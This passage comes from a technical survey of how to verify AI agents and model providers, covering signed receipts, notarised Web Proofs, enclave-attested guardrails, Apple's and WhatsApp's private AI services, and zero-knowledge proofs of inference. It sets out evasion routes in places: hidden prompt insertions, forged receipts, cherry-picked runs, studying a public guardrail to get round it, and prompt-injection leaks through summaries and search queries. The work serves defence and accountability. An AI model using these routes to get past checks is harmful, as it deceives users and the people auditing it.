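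5. The company checks that the records lead from its own *r* to *r*₂ without a gap, and that it trusts everyone who signed.

Every hash uses the same rule and random number, so an intermediary cannot switch to a more lenient rule. The records contain hashes and the name of a policy, such as one for converting formats, but not the changed text. If a gateway documents its change exactly, the company can make the same change to its own copy and compare the hashes. Otherwise the company has to rely on the gateway's report of what changed.

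Similar records cover changes to the model's answer. For example, a gateway might remove a passport number. The provider signs the original answer, and the gateway signs a record linking the original to the edited version. The company can check the signatures without seeing the passport number.

### A gateway that adds a sentence

If the gateway adds "favor our partner airline" to the request without recording the change, the provider receives a different request and signs its hash, *r*′. The company computes *r* from its own copy, finds that the hashes differ and rejects the reply. The gateway cannot avoid detection by removing the receipt, because the company required one, or by editing it, because that would invalidate the provider's signature.

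A gateway that signs a record of the change might succeed. If the company accepts any change from that gateway, all the checks pass. Guan acknowledges that AEX does not show whether an accepted change was correct or reasonable. The company could protect itself by accepting only changes it can reproduce on its own copy.

The risk is greater if the gateway is also the issuer and the company does not ask for the provider's signature. The gateway can then send the altered request to the provider and sign *r* and *o* as though it had added nothing. The receipt is false, but its hashes match and its signature is valid. Any malicious issuer can do this, including a provider. An issuer publishes its public key on its own website, so finding the key there shows who signed but not whether they are honest. Guan leaves customers to decide which issuers to trust.

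Other designs try to make the gateway itself trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the part of the gateway that handles messages in a trusted execution environment, where the gateway's operator cannot read or alter them. This adds about 6 milliseconds per request and needs no help from the provider, but it assumes the provider is honest. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) also uses attested software, and lets the customer limit in advance which providers the gateway may use.

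### Streamed replies and the cost of checking

Models often send a reply in pieces as they write it. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request:

*h*₀ = H(*r* ‖ *e*)

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*i* ‖ *c*ᵢ))

Here *e* is the hash of the request after any recorded changes, and *c*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of the reply. The last piece carries a signed receipt for the final value of the chain. This receipt reveals any change to the pieces or their order, and it is missing if the reply stops early.

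The provider can also sign checkpoints while it sends the reply, so that the customer can rely on the pieces that have already arrived. AEX does not allow checkpoints when a gateway rewrites the reply, because the customer no longer receives the pieces that the provider signed. The customer then has to wait for the final receipt, so an agent should not book a flight based on only the first half of such a reply.

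Guan built a prototype and ran each of five setups 20 times. The median checking time was 0.5 milliseconds for a simple reply, just under 1 millisecond for a request that two intermediaries had changed, and 1.5 milliseconds for a rewritten stream. Everything ran on one computer with a simulated provider. All five setups used AEX, so the results do not show how much time AEX adds to a request.

### VET: checking the company that runs the agent

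A traveler can check an AEX receipt for the travel company's request only if they know exactly what the company sent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The main adversary it considers is the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's software. It cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) starts with an Agent Identity Document, which describes the agent and how to check each of its parts. The sample document, for a trading agent, lists the model, the address of its API, hashes of the code that builds requests and interprets replies, and the public key needed to check the evidence. Each tool has a similar entry. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so a host that switched to another model would be running a different agent.

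The host then has to show what it exchanged with the model's API. A copy of an ordinary encrypted conversation would not be enough, because both ends of the connection hold the same keys and the host could have written the provider's replies itself. Web Proofs solve this by involving a notary:

1. The host and the notary jointly open an encrypted connection to the provider. Neither can complete it alone.
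2. The host sends its request and receives the reply. The notary takes part in the encryption but cannot read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The host gives a verifier the signed commitment and the parts of the exchange it wants to disclose. It can leave out secrets such as its password for the API.
5. The verifier checks the notary's signature and compares the disclosed text with the Agent Identity Document.

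The provider does not have to change anything. If the travel company declared its house rules in the document and later added a line about a partner airline, a verifier who could read the full request would find the line. If the company kept its system prompt confidential, the verifier would need further proof that the hidden text contained only the declared rules.

### The price of a Web Proof

Grigor and colleagues measured response times with short messages of fixed length:

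| Model | Direct call | First message with a Web Proof | 32nd message with a Web Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

The added time depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. It grows during a conversation because the host resends the full history with every message. Grigor and colleagues describe the total time as typically less than three times that of direct calls. This fits the average for Claude Haiku 4.5 over 32 messages, about 4.2 seconds each, but the last messages took longer. The direct times come from single messages, so the table slightly overstates the difference late in a conversation.

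Notaries also limit how much text can be sent. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 kilobytes of outgoing text per connection, and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 English words. Many agents work with far longer contexts. The host could summarize old messages to save space, but the model would then receive the summary instead of the original text.

Web Proofs are more practical for agents that make occasional, important decisions. Grigor and colleagues built such an agent, VeriTrade, which looks up market data, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade and publishes evidence with each decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof. Sending the request through a trusted execution environment instead took 4.2 seconds, but that environment would have handled the agent's prompts and API password in readable form. VeriTrade uses this faster method only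 for public market data.

The evidence depends on an honest notary. Someone who stole the notary's signing key could forge a conversation that never took place. To reduce this risk, several notaries could share the role, or a notary could run in a trusted execution environment, though the latter made a 32-message session about 12 percent slower. The host can also delay results, reuse an old proof or publish only the results it likes. For example, the travel company could run its agent five times and show the traveler only the answer that recommended its partner, and that answer would still have a valid proof.

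### Who has to cooperate

| Method | Who has to take part | Who could supply false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AEX, signed by the provider | Provider, customer and any gateway that changes the text | Provider |
| AEX, signed by a gateway | Gateway and customer | Gateway |
| Web Proofs | Host and notary | Host and notary together, if both are dishonest |

A travel company that distrusts its gateway would benefit most from receipts signed by the provider, but it cannot introduce them by itself. Wu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the gateways they tested did not support such checks. The company could start using Web Proofs without asking the provider, as long as it connected to the provider directly.

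If the connection goes to a gateway, the Web Proof covers only the exchange with the gateway. In the GPT-4o test in the table, for example, Grigor and colleagues reached the model through a service called RedPill. A proof from that test would show what RedPill returned, but not what RedPill sent to OpenAI. A receipt signed by OpenAI could cover the exchange between RedPill and OpenAI.

### Behind the provider's API

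Neither method covers what the provider adds to a request after its API receives it. In 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date, and the answer came from a message that OpenAI had added. A valid AEX receipt or Web Proof could have covered his question and the model's answer. Guan's software would have labeled the exchange "verified_complete" even though neither record would have covered OpenAI's message.

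AEX has a place for the hash of the request as the provider finally ran it. A provider could include its own additions in the hashed request, but the customer cannot tell whether it has left something out. Guan states that AEX cannot prove the absence of hidden prompts, private document searches or internal policy text, or show which version of a model ran. Grigor and colleagues assume that the provider's API behaves as described.

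The input-token count can help reveal a hidden addition, but it also comes from the provider, and Wu and colleagues point out that signing the count does not show that it is correct. Guan suggests combining AEX with attested hardware, so that a provider's receipt would come with evidence of which software handled the request.

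## Proof-of-Guardrail: hardware attestation for an agent

Special hardware can provide evidence of which software handled a request. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor or server that even the server's owner should not be able to read or alter. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent out servers that have them. A TEE can also issue an attestation, which is a statement identifying the program running inside it. Remote attestation means that the person checking the statement has no access to the machine.

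### From public code to a signed measurement

Suppose the travel company wants to show its customers that its server runs a particular program. The process has five steps:

1. The company publishes the source code. Anyone can build the program from it and hash the result, which gives the expected measurement, *m*.
2. The server loads the program into the TEE. Before the program starts, the TEE hashes it and records its own measurement, *m*′.
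3. The program receives a customer's message *x*, produces a reply *r* and computes *d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*).
4. The TEE signs the measurement and this hash together: *σ* = Sign(*m*′ ‖ *d*, *K*). The private key *K* stays inside the protected hardware, and a certificate from the hardware maker or cloud company vouches for it.
5. The customer's software checks the signature and the certificate, compares *m*′ with *m*, and hashes its own copies of the message and reply to compare them with *d*.

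The TEE signs whatever hash the program supplies and does not check whether *d* describes a real conversation. Customers can rely on *d* only because the published code computes it from the real message and reply, and the measurement shows that this code ran. If the company rewrote the program to sign invented conversations, the measurement would change.

The measurement covers only what the TEE hashed at the start. A file that the program reads later can change the program's behavior without changing *m*′. This limitation lets a developer prove that one part of an agent ran while keeping another part secret.

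### A public filter around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to guardrails, programs that check an agent's answers or tool calls against safety rules. A developer can advertise a guardrail and then skip or weaken it, and remote users cannot tell. Publishing the whole agent would let users check, but developers often consider their system prompts trade secrets.

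Proof-of-Guardrail therefore puts the guardrail in a public program called the wrapper. The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. The wrapper passes each user's message to the agent, applies the guardrail to what the agent does, and returns the reply with a new attestation. Users can check, without seeing the agent, that the advertised guardrail was in place.

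Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and talk to people on services such as Telegram. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs of Amazon Web Services (AWS). When the enclave starts, the wrapper sets up a local server as OpenClaw's only connection to a language model, so every message, tool call and answer must pass through the guardrail.

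The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki is a fact-checking tool that picks out the claims in an answer and looks them up on the web.

Users have to trust AWS to measure the wrapper correctly and protect the signing key. Jin and colleagues argue that a developer who already rents servers from AWS doesn't need another company as an auditor. But a developer's choice to use AWS doesn't mean that users trust it.

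### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation (100 trials), or the reply shown to the user (100 trials). Verification failed in every trial. These results confirm that the software compares the hashes and checks the signature as intended. None of the trials changed the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.

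Running in the enclave made each task 25 to 38 percent slower:

| Task | Outside the enclave | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Reply to a safety test question | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. For factual questions, most of the delay came from Loki, which took 16 seconds even outside the enclave.

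The enclave has to hold a complete small operating system and the guardrail's software in memory, so it needs a larger server. The server used in the tests cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, not counting calls to language models.

### Why a valid proof does not mean a safe agent

A guardrail can run exactly as published and still miss harmful content. On a set of test conversations, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, so it caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two:

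F1 = 2 × (0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

Loki did better, with an F1 score of 0.76 for false statements. An agent with either guardrail could present a valid proof alongside a reply that the guardrail had wrongly approved.

A dishonest developer can also exploit these mistakes. Users need the guardrail's code to be public to compute the expected measurement, but this also lets the developer study the guardrail and look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They warn against interpreting or advertising Proof-of-Guardrail as proof of safety.

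The private agent might also interfere with the guardrail directly, for example by running commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, and not their own programs. The wrapper would still need to be free of security flaws, because OpenClaw can write and run code when instructed to.

Few users will judge a guardrail's quality for themselves. Jin and colleagues hope that researchers will agree on which guardrails count as good practice, so that users can ask for proof that an agent uses one of them. This would help users avoid poor guardrails, but a developer could still look for weaknesses in a good one.

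### A hidden instruction behind a valid proof

Suppose the travel company adopts Proof-of-Guardrail and adds "favor our partner airline" to its system prompt. The prompt is part of the private agent, so the wrapper's measurement stays the same. The hash of the message and reply also matches, because the company has changed neither since the agent replied. Llama Guard 3 is unlikely to flag a flight recommendation as unsafe, and Loki may confirm that every statement about the flight is true. The traveler receives a valid proof but does not learn of the instruction.

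The proof does protect the traveler's own message. If the company changed "refundable" to "cheapest" before passing the message to the wrapper, the wrapper would hash the altered version, and the traveler's software would find that this hash didn't match the hash of the original.

The Telegram version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated does not offer this protection, because it hashes only the reply. A developer could ask the agent one question and show the attested answer to someone who had asked a different one. The agent also writes its reply twice, once for the attestation and once for the chat, and the wording can differ. In a published sample, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency. The chat answer begins "No. You should not put the entire," while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole." If the sample is an exact copy, the chat reply would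 fail verification even though nobody had tampered with it.

The agent in the sample also states that the TEE has been verified, but any chatbot can write that sentence, so the user has to check the signature and hashes with separate software.

The language model runs outside the enclave too. OpenClaw used GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the attestation does not cover any text the provider added to the request. The wrapper can confirm it is connecting to the genuine API by accepting only a particular certificate, but it cannot check what happens behind that API. Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached it through the gateway OpenRouter. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a safety check and acted on the answer, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the answer. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust these services.

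To better protect the inputs without revealing them, the wrapper could compute a commitment to the system prompt when it loads the private agent, and include that commitment in every attestation. If the company used the same random number each time, customers could see whether the prompt had changed between two replies. VET instead has the host declare the agent's parts in advance. Jin and colleagues do not include a hash of the agent, but WhatsApp uses hashes of confidential prompts in a much larger system.

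### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Two large consumer services use attestation to protect requests to language models. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for tasks that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run, such as summarizing an email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the device checks a server's attestation before sending anything, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. An intermediary cannot read the request, so it cannot choose specific words to change. The device will not use a server that fails the check, so users don't have to ask for a proof.

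A phone can verify the hash of the software a server runs, but it cannot judge whether that software is trustworthy. Apple therefore publishes the hashes of all the code in a log from which it cannot remove entries without detection. The phone accepts only software listed there, so Apple could not use a special version to spy on one person without listing it where researchers could find it.

Apple also publishes the compiled programs, or binaries, so that researchers can examine them and compare their hashes with the log. Apple may take up to 90 days after a log entry to release the software. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can also read the source code of certain components and run the server software on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on its servers.

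At its 2026 developer conference, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google's servers, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries for these servers too. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices reject anything that Apple has not approved. Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually during a summer preview.

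In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, independent researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Apple's devices use the documented protocol, but noted that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's binaries from source code. Outsiders can match a binary to the log, but they have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

Dittmar and colleagues also found differences between the published code and the service's behavior. The code checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use the service, but the servers still answered when the researchers replaced that signature with zeros. The researchers concluded that the check did not seem to be active. This flaw does not expose anyone's request, and an attacker would still need a second, valid token. But it shows that a running service may not use a security check that appears in its published code.

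### Apple's prompts

In its announcements, Apple promises access to code and binaries but does not mention system prompts. Outsiders may still be able to read some of them, because the user's device assembles the prompt it sends. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* reports that a Reddit user found what appeared to be prompts in a Mac's system files, though it was unclear whether Apple's models used them in that form.

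Dittmar and colleagues also changed the system prompt from their own Mac, after turning off some of its security features. Apple's model had refused to choose between identical résumés under different names. When they changed the prompt to force a choice, it always picked the first résumé. At least some of the instructions therefore come from the device, and a determined researcher can look for them there.

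The servers might add other instructions. The contents list of Apple's security guide, recorded by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, includes settings and files that Apple can send to a running server, and an agent that uses tools over several turns. Such an agent normally needs instructions, but the list does not show where they are stored or whether researchers can read them.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

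Meta announced Private Processing in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025). It lets Meta's models summarize messages or suggest wording without giving Meta access to the messages. The system uses TEEs made by AMD and NVIDIA. As with Apple's service, the user's phone checks an attestation before sending a request.

According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026), the TEE accepts models and system prompts loaded after startup only if their hashes are in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The TEE then includes Cloudflare's signatures in the attestation. Meta therefore has to log a new hash before it can change a system prompt, whereas the developer in Proof-of-Guardrail can change the secret prompt without leaving any trace in the attestation.

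Outsiders still cannot read the prompts. Meta releases logged items it classes as "auditable", including all binaries, to eligible researchers, but it classes system prompts and models as "private".

| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | Published by Apple | Kept by Cloudflare |
| Binaries | Anyone can inspect them | Eligible researchers can inspect them |
| System prompts | Not on Apple's list of published items | Hash in the log, text private |

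The hashes make it harder for Meta to secretly give one person a special prompt, because that prompt would need its own log entry. They also show when Meta introduces a new prompt. But if Meta added an instruction not to recommend regulators, like the one hidden in WhatsApp's help pages, outsiders would see only a new hash.

An auditor can read confidential prompts on the public's behalf. In 2025 Meta hired the security company NCC Group to review the message summaries, including the system prompts. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. An auditor who had kept a prompt's hash could later use the log to check whether Meta had replaced the prompt, but would have to read the new one to judge the change.

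Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in any component that is not open source. They recommend publishing all the code in a form that outsiders can rebuild. Users also have to trust that Meta and Cloudflare are not colluding. Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so its main reason to refuse would be the risk to its reputation. Meta describes the log as simple, without the hash tree that some public logs use to let anyone check that old entries have not changed.

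### Messages, history and web searches

WhatsApp users can check what their phone contributed by turning on a report that records the messages the app sent to Private Processing, the responses, and the attestation with its log signatures. The report also lists the hashes of some shared files that the TEE loaded, such as a list of trending topics, so it covers more of the model's context than a receipt for the user's message alone would.

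The phone also stores the conversation and sends the history with each request. Unlike the travel company's server, Private Processing doesn't keep the conversation between requests, so there is no stored copy there for an employee or an intruder to edit.

The phone must check that an attestation is recent, because an attacker could otherwise reuse an old one. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's attestations originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone. According to Meta's current description, the phone sends a new random number for each connection and checks that the attestation contains it.

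A message from a stranger can still contain a prompt injection, and the attested software will pass it to the model unchanged. NCC Group found that malicious messages could leak a conversation through a web address in the summary, much as EchoLeak did with an image address. Meta's overview states that prompt injection cannot expose data to outsiders, because features built on Private Processing do not share data with anyone else.

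The same document, however, describes an optional web search. The model writes a query based on the user's prompt and the conversation, and the query leaves the TEE unencrypted and goes to Meta's other servers and an outside search engine. Meta allows at most five queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection. An injected instruction could therefore leak at most 500 characters per prompt this way, enough for a password or an address. Users can see the exact queries and can turn the feature off.

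### Trust in the hardware

All these systems depend on the hardware to measure software accurately and keep its keys secret. Researchers have broken several generations of TEEs by extracting keys, observing side effects of the computation or tampering with the machines, so a valid attestation can come from a compromised server.

The systems also differ in who vouches for the hardware. AWS does so for Proof-of-Guardrail, and AMD and NVIDIA do so for Private Processing. On the original Private Cloud Compute servers, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and publishes the log, although an outside observer monitors how it prepares the servers. For the servers at Google, Apple requires attestations backed by at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so a single dishonest or hacked vendor could not forge the evidence for those components.

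## zkAgent: mathematical proof of an agent's run

A zero-knowledge proof can provide evidence of what a model computed without relying on a hardware maker. After running the model, the provider produces a short file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The file shows that the output follows from a particular input and a particular set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without revealing the weights. Producing the file takes far more computing than running the model. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs from a single answer to an agent's whole run, including the results of its tools.

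### Turning a computation into equations

Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. It multiplies each by an input and adds the results. For the inputs 3 and 5 it outputs 31. To justify that output, the provider has to know numbers that satisfy three equations:

*a* = 3*w*₁, *b* = 5*w*₂, *a* + *b* = 31

The weights 2 and 5 satisfy them, but so do many other pairs. The provider therefore publishes a commitment to its weights beforehand and has to use that pair. The same method applies to a real language model, with billions of equations.

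Checking every equation would take as long as running the model and would expose the weights. Instead, the provider commits to all the values in the computation, and the verifier tests all the equations at once. Let *e*ᵢ be the difference between the two sides of equation *i*, which is zero if the equation holds. The differences form a polynomial:

*E*(*z*) = *e*₁ + *e*₂*z* + *e*₃*z*² + … + *e*ₙ*z*ⁿ⁻¹

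*E*(*z*) is zero for every *z* if all the equations hold, but for at most *n* − 1 values of *z* if even one fails. A verifier who picks *z* at random from about 2^128 numbers will therefore almost certainly detect a failure. With a billion equations, a false computation would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

Further cryptography lets the verifier confirm that *E*(*z*) is zero without seeing the values behind it. In practice, software computes *z* from a hash of the provider's commitments, so the provider cannot choose a convenient value and the verifier need not be online. Actual systems use more elaborate versions of this test to produce short proofs called SNARKs.

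For a language model, the public part of the statement being proved is the model's architecture *A*, the context *x*, the output *y* and a commitment *C* to the weights, as Gong, Liu and Li explain in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026). The weights *W* are private. A valid proof shows that some weights *W* match *C* and that running *A* with those weights on *x* gives *y*.

### The prompt inside the statement

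The context *x* is the complete sequence of tokens, so the statement being proved covers all the text the model receives. Suppose the provider adds "favor our partner airline" to the travel company's request, and the model recommends the partner. The provider would then have to prove that the committed model gives this recommendation for the original request. If the model would not have recommended the partner without the added text, that claim is false and the provider cannot feasibly produce a proof.

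Most other methods cannot rule out such an addition. An AEX receipt signed by the provider depends on the provider's honesty, and a Web Proof covers only what enters and leaves the API. A proof of inference covers the model's calculation, so it shows that the answer is the one the model gives for this text, though it does not show that the provider never ran the model on another text.

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the proof also has to cover the random choices. Gong and colleagues describe systems that make these choices repeatable with a public seed, a number that determines all of them. The provider has to commit to the seed in advance or let the customer contribute to it. Otherwise, the provider could read the request, try several seeds and keep the answer it preferred. If an honest run recommended the partner 20 percent of the time, five tries would produce at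 least one such recommendation with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

### A system prompt that stays private

If the travel company doesn't want travelers to read its system prompt *p*, it can move the prompt to the private side of the statement and leave only the March 1 commitment, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *p*), on the public side. The proof then shows that the model produced this answer from some text matching *c*, followed by the traveler's public message. The commitment alone could not show that the model had received the prompt.

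The traveler still cannot read the prompt. If the March 1 prompt already contained the line about the partner airline, every proof would still be valid. An auditor could read the prompt and vouch for it, and the proofs would then show that the model received that text.

Similarly, Gong and colleagues point out that a commitment to private weights does not show what kind of model those weights make up.

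### From one answer to a whole run

zkAgent is designed for a dishonest provider. Even if an agent's software runs on the user's own device, the model runs behind the provider's API, and so do tools that the provider hosts, such as web search. The provider could substitute a cheaper model or invent a tool result to influence the agent's next step. For example, it could return a made-up search result in which every refundable fare to Lisbon has sold out.

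According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems proved only the central part of a single inference. zkAgent's proof starts with the tokens and includes looking up the list of numbers that represents each token and encoding the token's position. If the proof started after those steps, the provider could prepare the numbers from a different text. The proof also covers decoding, in which software turns the model's final numbers into the next token.

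An agent's run contains many of these inferences because the model produces one token at a time. Proving each inference separately would repeat most of the work. What a model computes at one position in a text depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a single pass through the finished transcript reproduces the calculation behind every token the model chose. zkAgent avoids the repeated work by proving that single pass once the run is over.

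Suppose the travel agent calls the model six times, and its context grows from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens in equal steps. Six separate passes would cover 42,000 tokens, while one pass over the final transcript would cover 12,000. The saving would be much greater compared with proving every generated token separately.

Rounding could make this shortcut fail. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they must scale and round a model's fractions. If the scale depended on the text, rounding could differ between the run and the long final pass, and the results might not match. zkAgent avoids this by setting the scale from the weights alone.

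The shortcut also requires a transcript that only grows. If an agent replaces old turns with a summary, the contexts before and after are different sequences, and each would need its own pass.

### Evidence for tool results

A proof about the model cannot show where a tool result came from, because the result is part of the model's input. zkAgent adds a smaller proof for each tool result and combines all the proofs into one. The type of proof depends on the tool.

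If the tool is a program, such as a currency converter, the proof can come from a zkVM, which is software that runs an ordinary program and proves that it produced a given output from a given input. The provider then cannot substitute a different result.

If the result comes from another company's server, zkAgent uses zkTLS, which builds on TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for holding agents accountable, describes the process:

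1. The software connects to the server and records the whole exchange, including the server's certificate and the encrypted data.
2. It generates a proof that the certificate was valid and that it derived the encryption keys correctly.
3. The proof also shows that the server's response contained particular data, such as a fare of 380 euros, without revealing the keys or the rest of the response.

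Like Web Proofs, zkTLS needs a notary or similar witness, because a provider working alone could forge the airline's half of the conversation.

### What a booking would cost

Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For a transcript of 512 tokens, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in all, and checking took 0.42 seconds. By their measurements, the previous best system, zkGPT, was 767 times slower at proving, which would come to almost two days, and took 73 minutes to check. zkAgent also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking took 0.28 seconds. At the GPT-2 rate, that proving time would cover about 250 tokens, very little for a coding agent.

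GPT-2 is much too weak to book a flight, and it can read only 1,024 tokens at a time. Other systems have since proved the answers of much larger models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of an answer from GPT-2 or Google's small Gemma 3. In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced results for Gemma 4 31B, which noze examines in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, it can prove answers from Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens per second on one H100, an AI processor.

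The table applies each reported rate to the travel agent's 12,000 tokens. This assumes that the rate covers the whole context and stays the same for longer texts, which is optimistic because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

| System | Model | Reported rate | Time for 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.40 seconds per token | 80 minutes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | 69 minutes |
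| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 140 minutes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4 minutes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second | 2 minutes |

The rows use different models and hardware, so they do not measure progress on a single task. DeepProve can also reach 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. Llama 4 Maverick is a "mixture of experts" model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is easier to prove than its size suggests.

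Attestable's figures need the most caution. noze notes that the company called them alpha results, did not name its proof system and, as of August 12, had released nothing that lets outsiders repeat the tests. Attestable's system accepted at most 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's context window. FlashProve is open source, so others can test it.

If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, proving the booking with FlashProve would cost about 9 cents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so running the model alone would cost about a tenth of a cent. A traveler might well pay 9 cents for evidence about a 400-euro ticket, but a provider that answers billions of requests a day could not multiply its computing by 70 to prove every one.

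A provider could prove only some of its calls. Gong and colleagues describe services that answer immediately and produce a proof later if an auditor selects that call. If auditors picked one call in a hundred at random, the average overhead would fall from 95 times the usual computing to about 0.95 times, so the provider would need roughly twice its usual computing in total. The provider would also have to sign a commitment to each context and answer at the time of the call, or it could change them after learning which calls the auditor had picked. At this sampling rate, the auditor would have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 100 altered calls, but only a 1 percent chance of selecting the altered call if there were just one.

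### NanoZK: a proof for each layer

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, takes a narrower approach. NanoZK proves one pass through a model, without tool calls or an agent's later steps. It divides the pass into the model's layers, which process the text one after another, and produces separate proofs for each. A hash chain connects them:

*c*₀ → *c*₁ → *c*₂ → … → *c*(output)

Here *c*₀ commits to the input, and each later value commits to the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The verifier checks that every layer used the committed weights and started from the numbers the previous layer produced. The proofs are independent, so many computers can work on them at once.

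The proofs for a model with 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, total about 83 kilobytes, while Attestable's take up 4 to 8 megabytes. Calculations that are hard to express as equations, such as exponentials, use tables of 65,536 precomputed values. Wang found no measurable loss of accuracy.

However, NanoZK is slow. The largest complete layer that Wang measured was one sixth as wide as a layer of the smallest GPT-2 and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. A complete layer twice as wide needed more than the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. Wang estimates that a graphics processor could prove a full-size GPT-2 layer in about 68 seconds, or all 12 in about 14 minutes. zkAgent's time of three and a half minutes for 512 tokens, by contrast, was measured. Checking can also take longer with NanoZK. One check of attention, the part of a layer that compares tokens with one another,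 took 3.4 seconds at a third of GPT-2's width.

An auditor can save time by checking only the layers where a change would affect the output most, as long as the provider cannot predict which layers will be checked. Wang presents this as a way to use a limited audit budget, since full assurance requires checking every layer.

NanoZK can keep the input private from the auditor, who then sees only *c*₀. But the argument that the hash chain hides the input holds only if the input is hard to guess, and a system prompt made mostly of boilerplate may not be. The provider always sees the input because it has to run the model on it.

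### A valid proof about the wrong fare

Proving some statements takes far less work than proving a model's computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which one agent proves a fact about a private number to another. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a customer's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to check, and it is 608 bytes long. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection could still claim that the order was within the limit, but it could not prove the claim if the committed amount exceeded the limit.

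However, the agent could commit to the wrong amount. Suppose an airline's agent has to prove that a confidential group fare is at most 400 euros. The airline's database lists the fare at 450 euros, but the agent commits to 380. The proof that 380 is at most 400 is valid, but it doesn't connect the committed value to the official record. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

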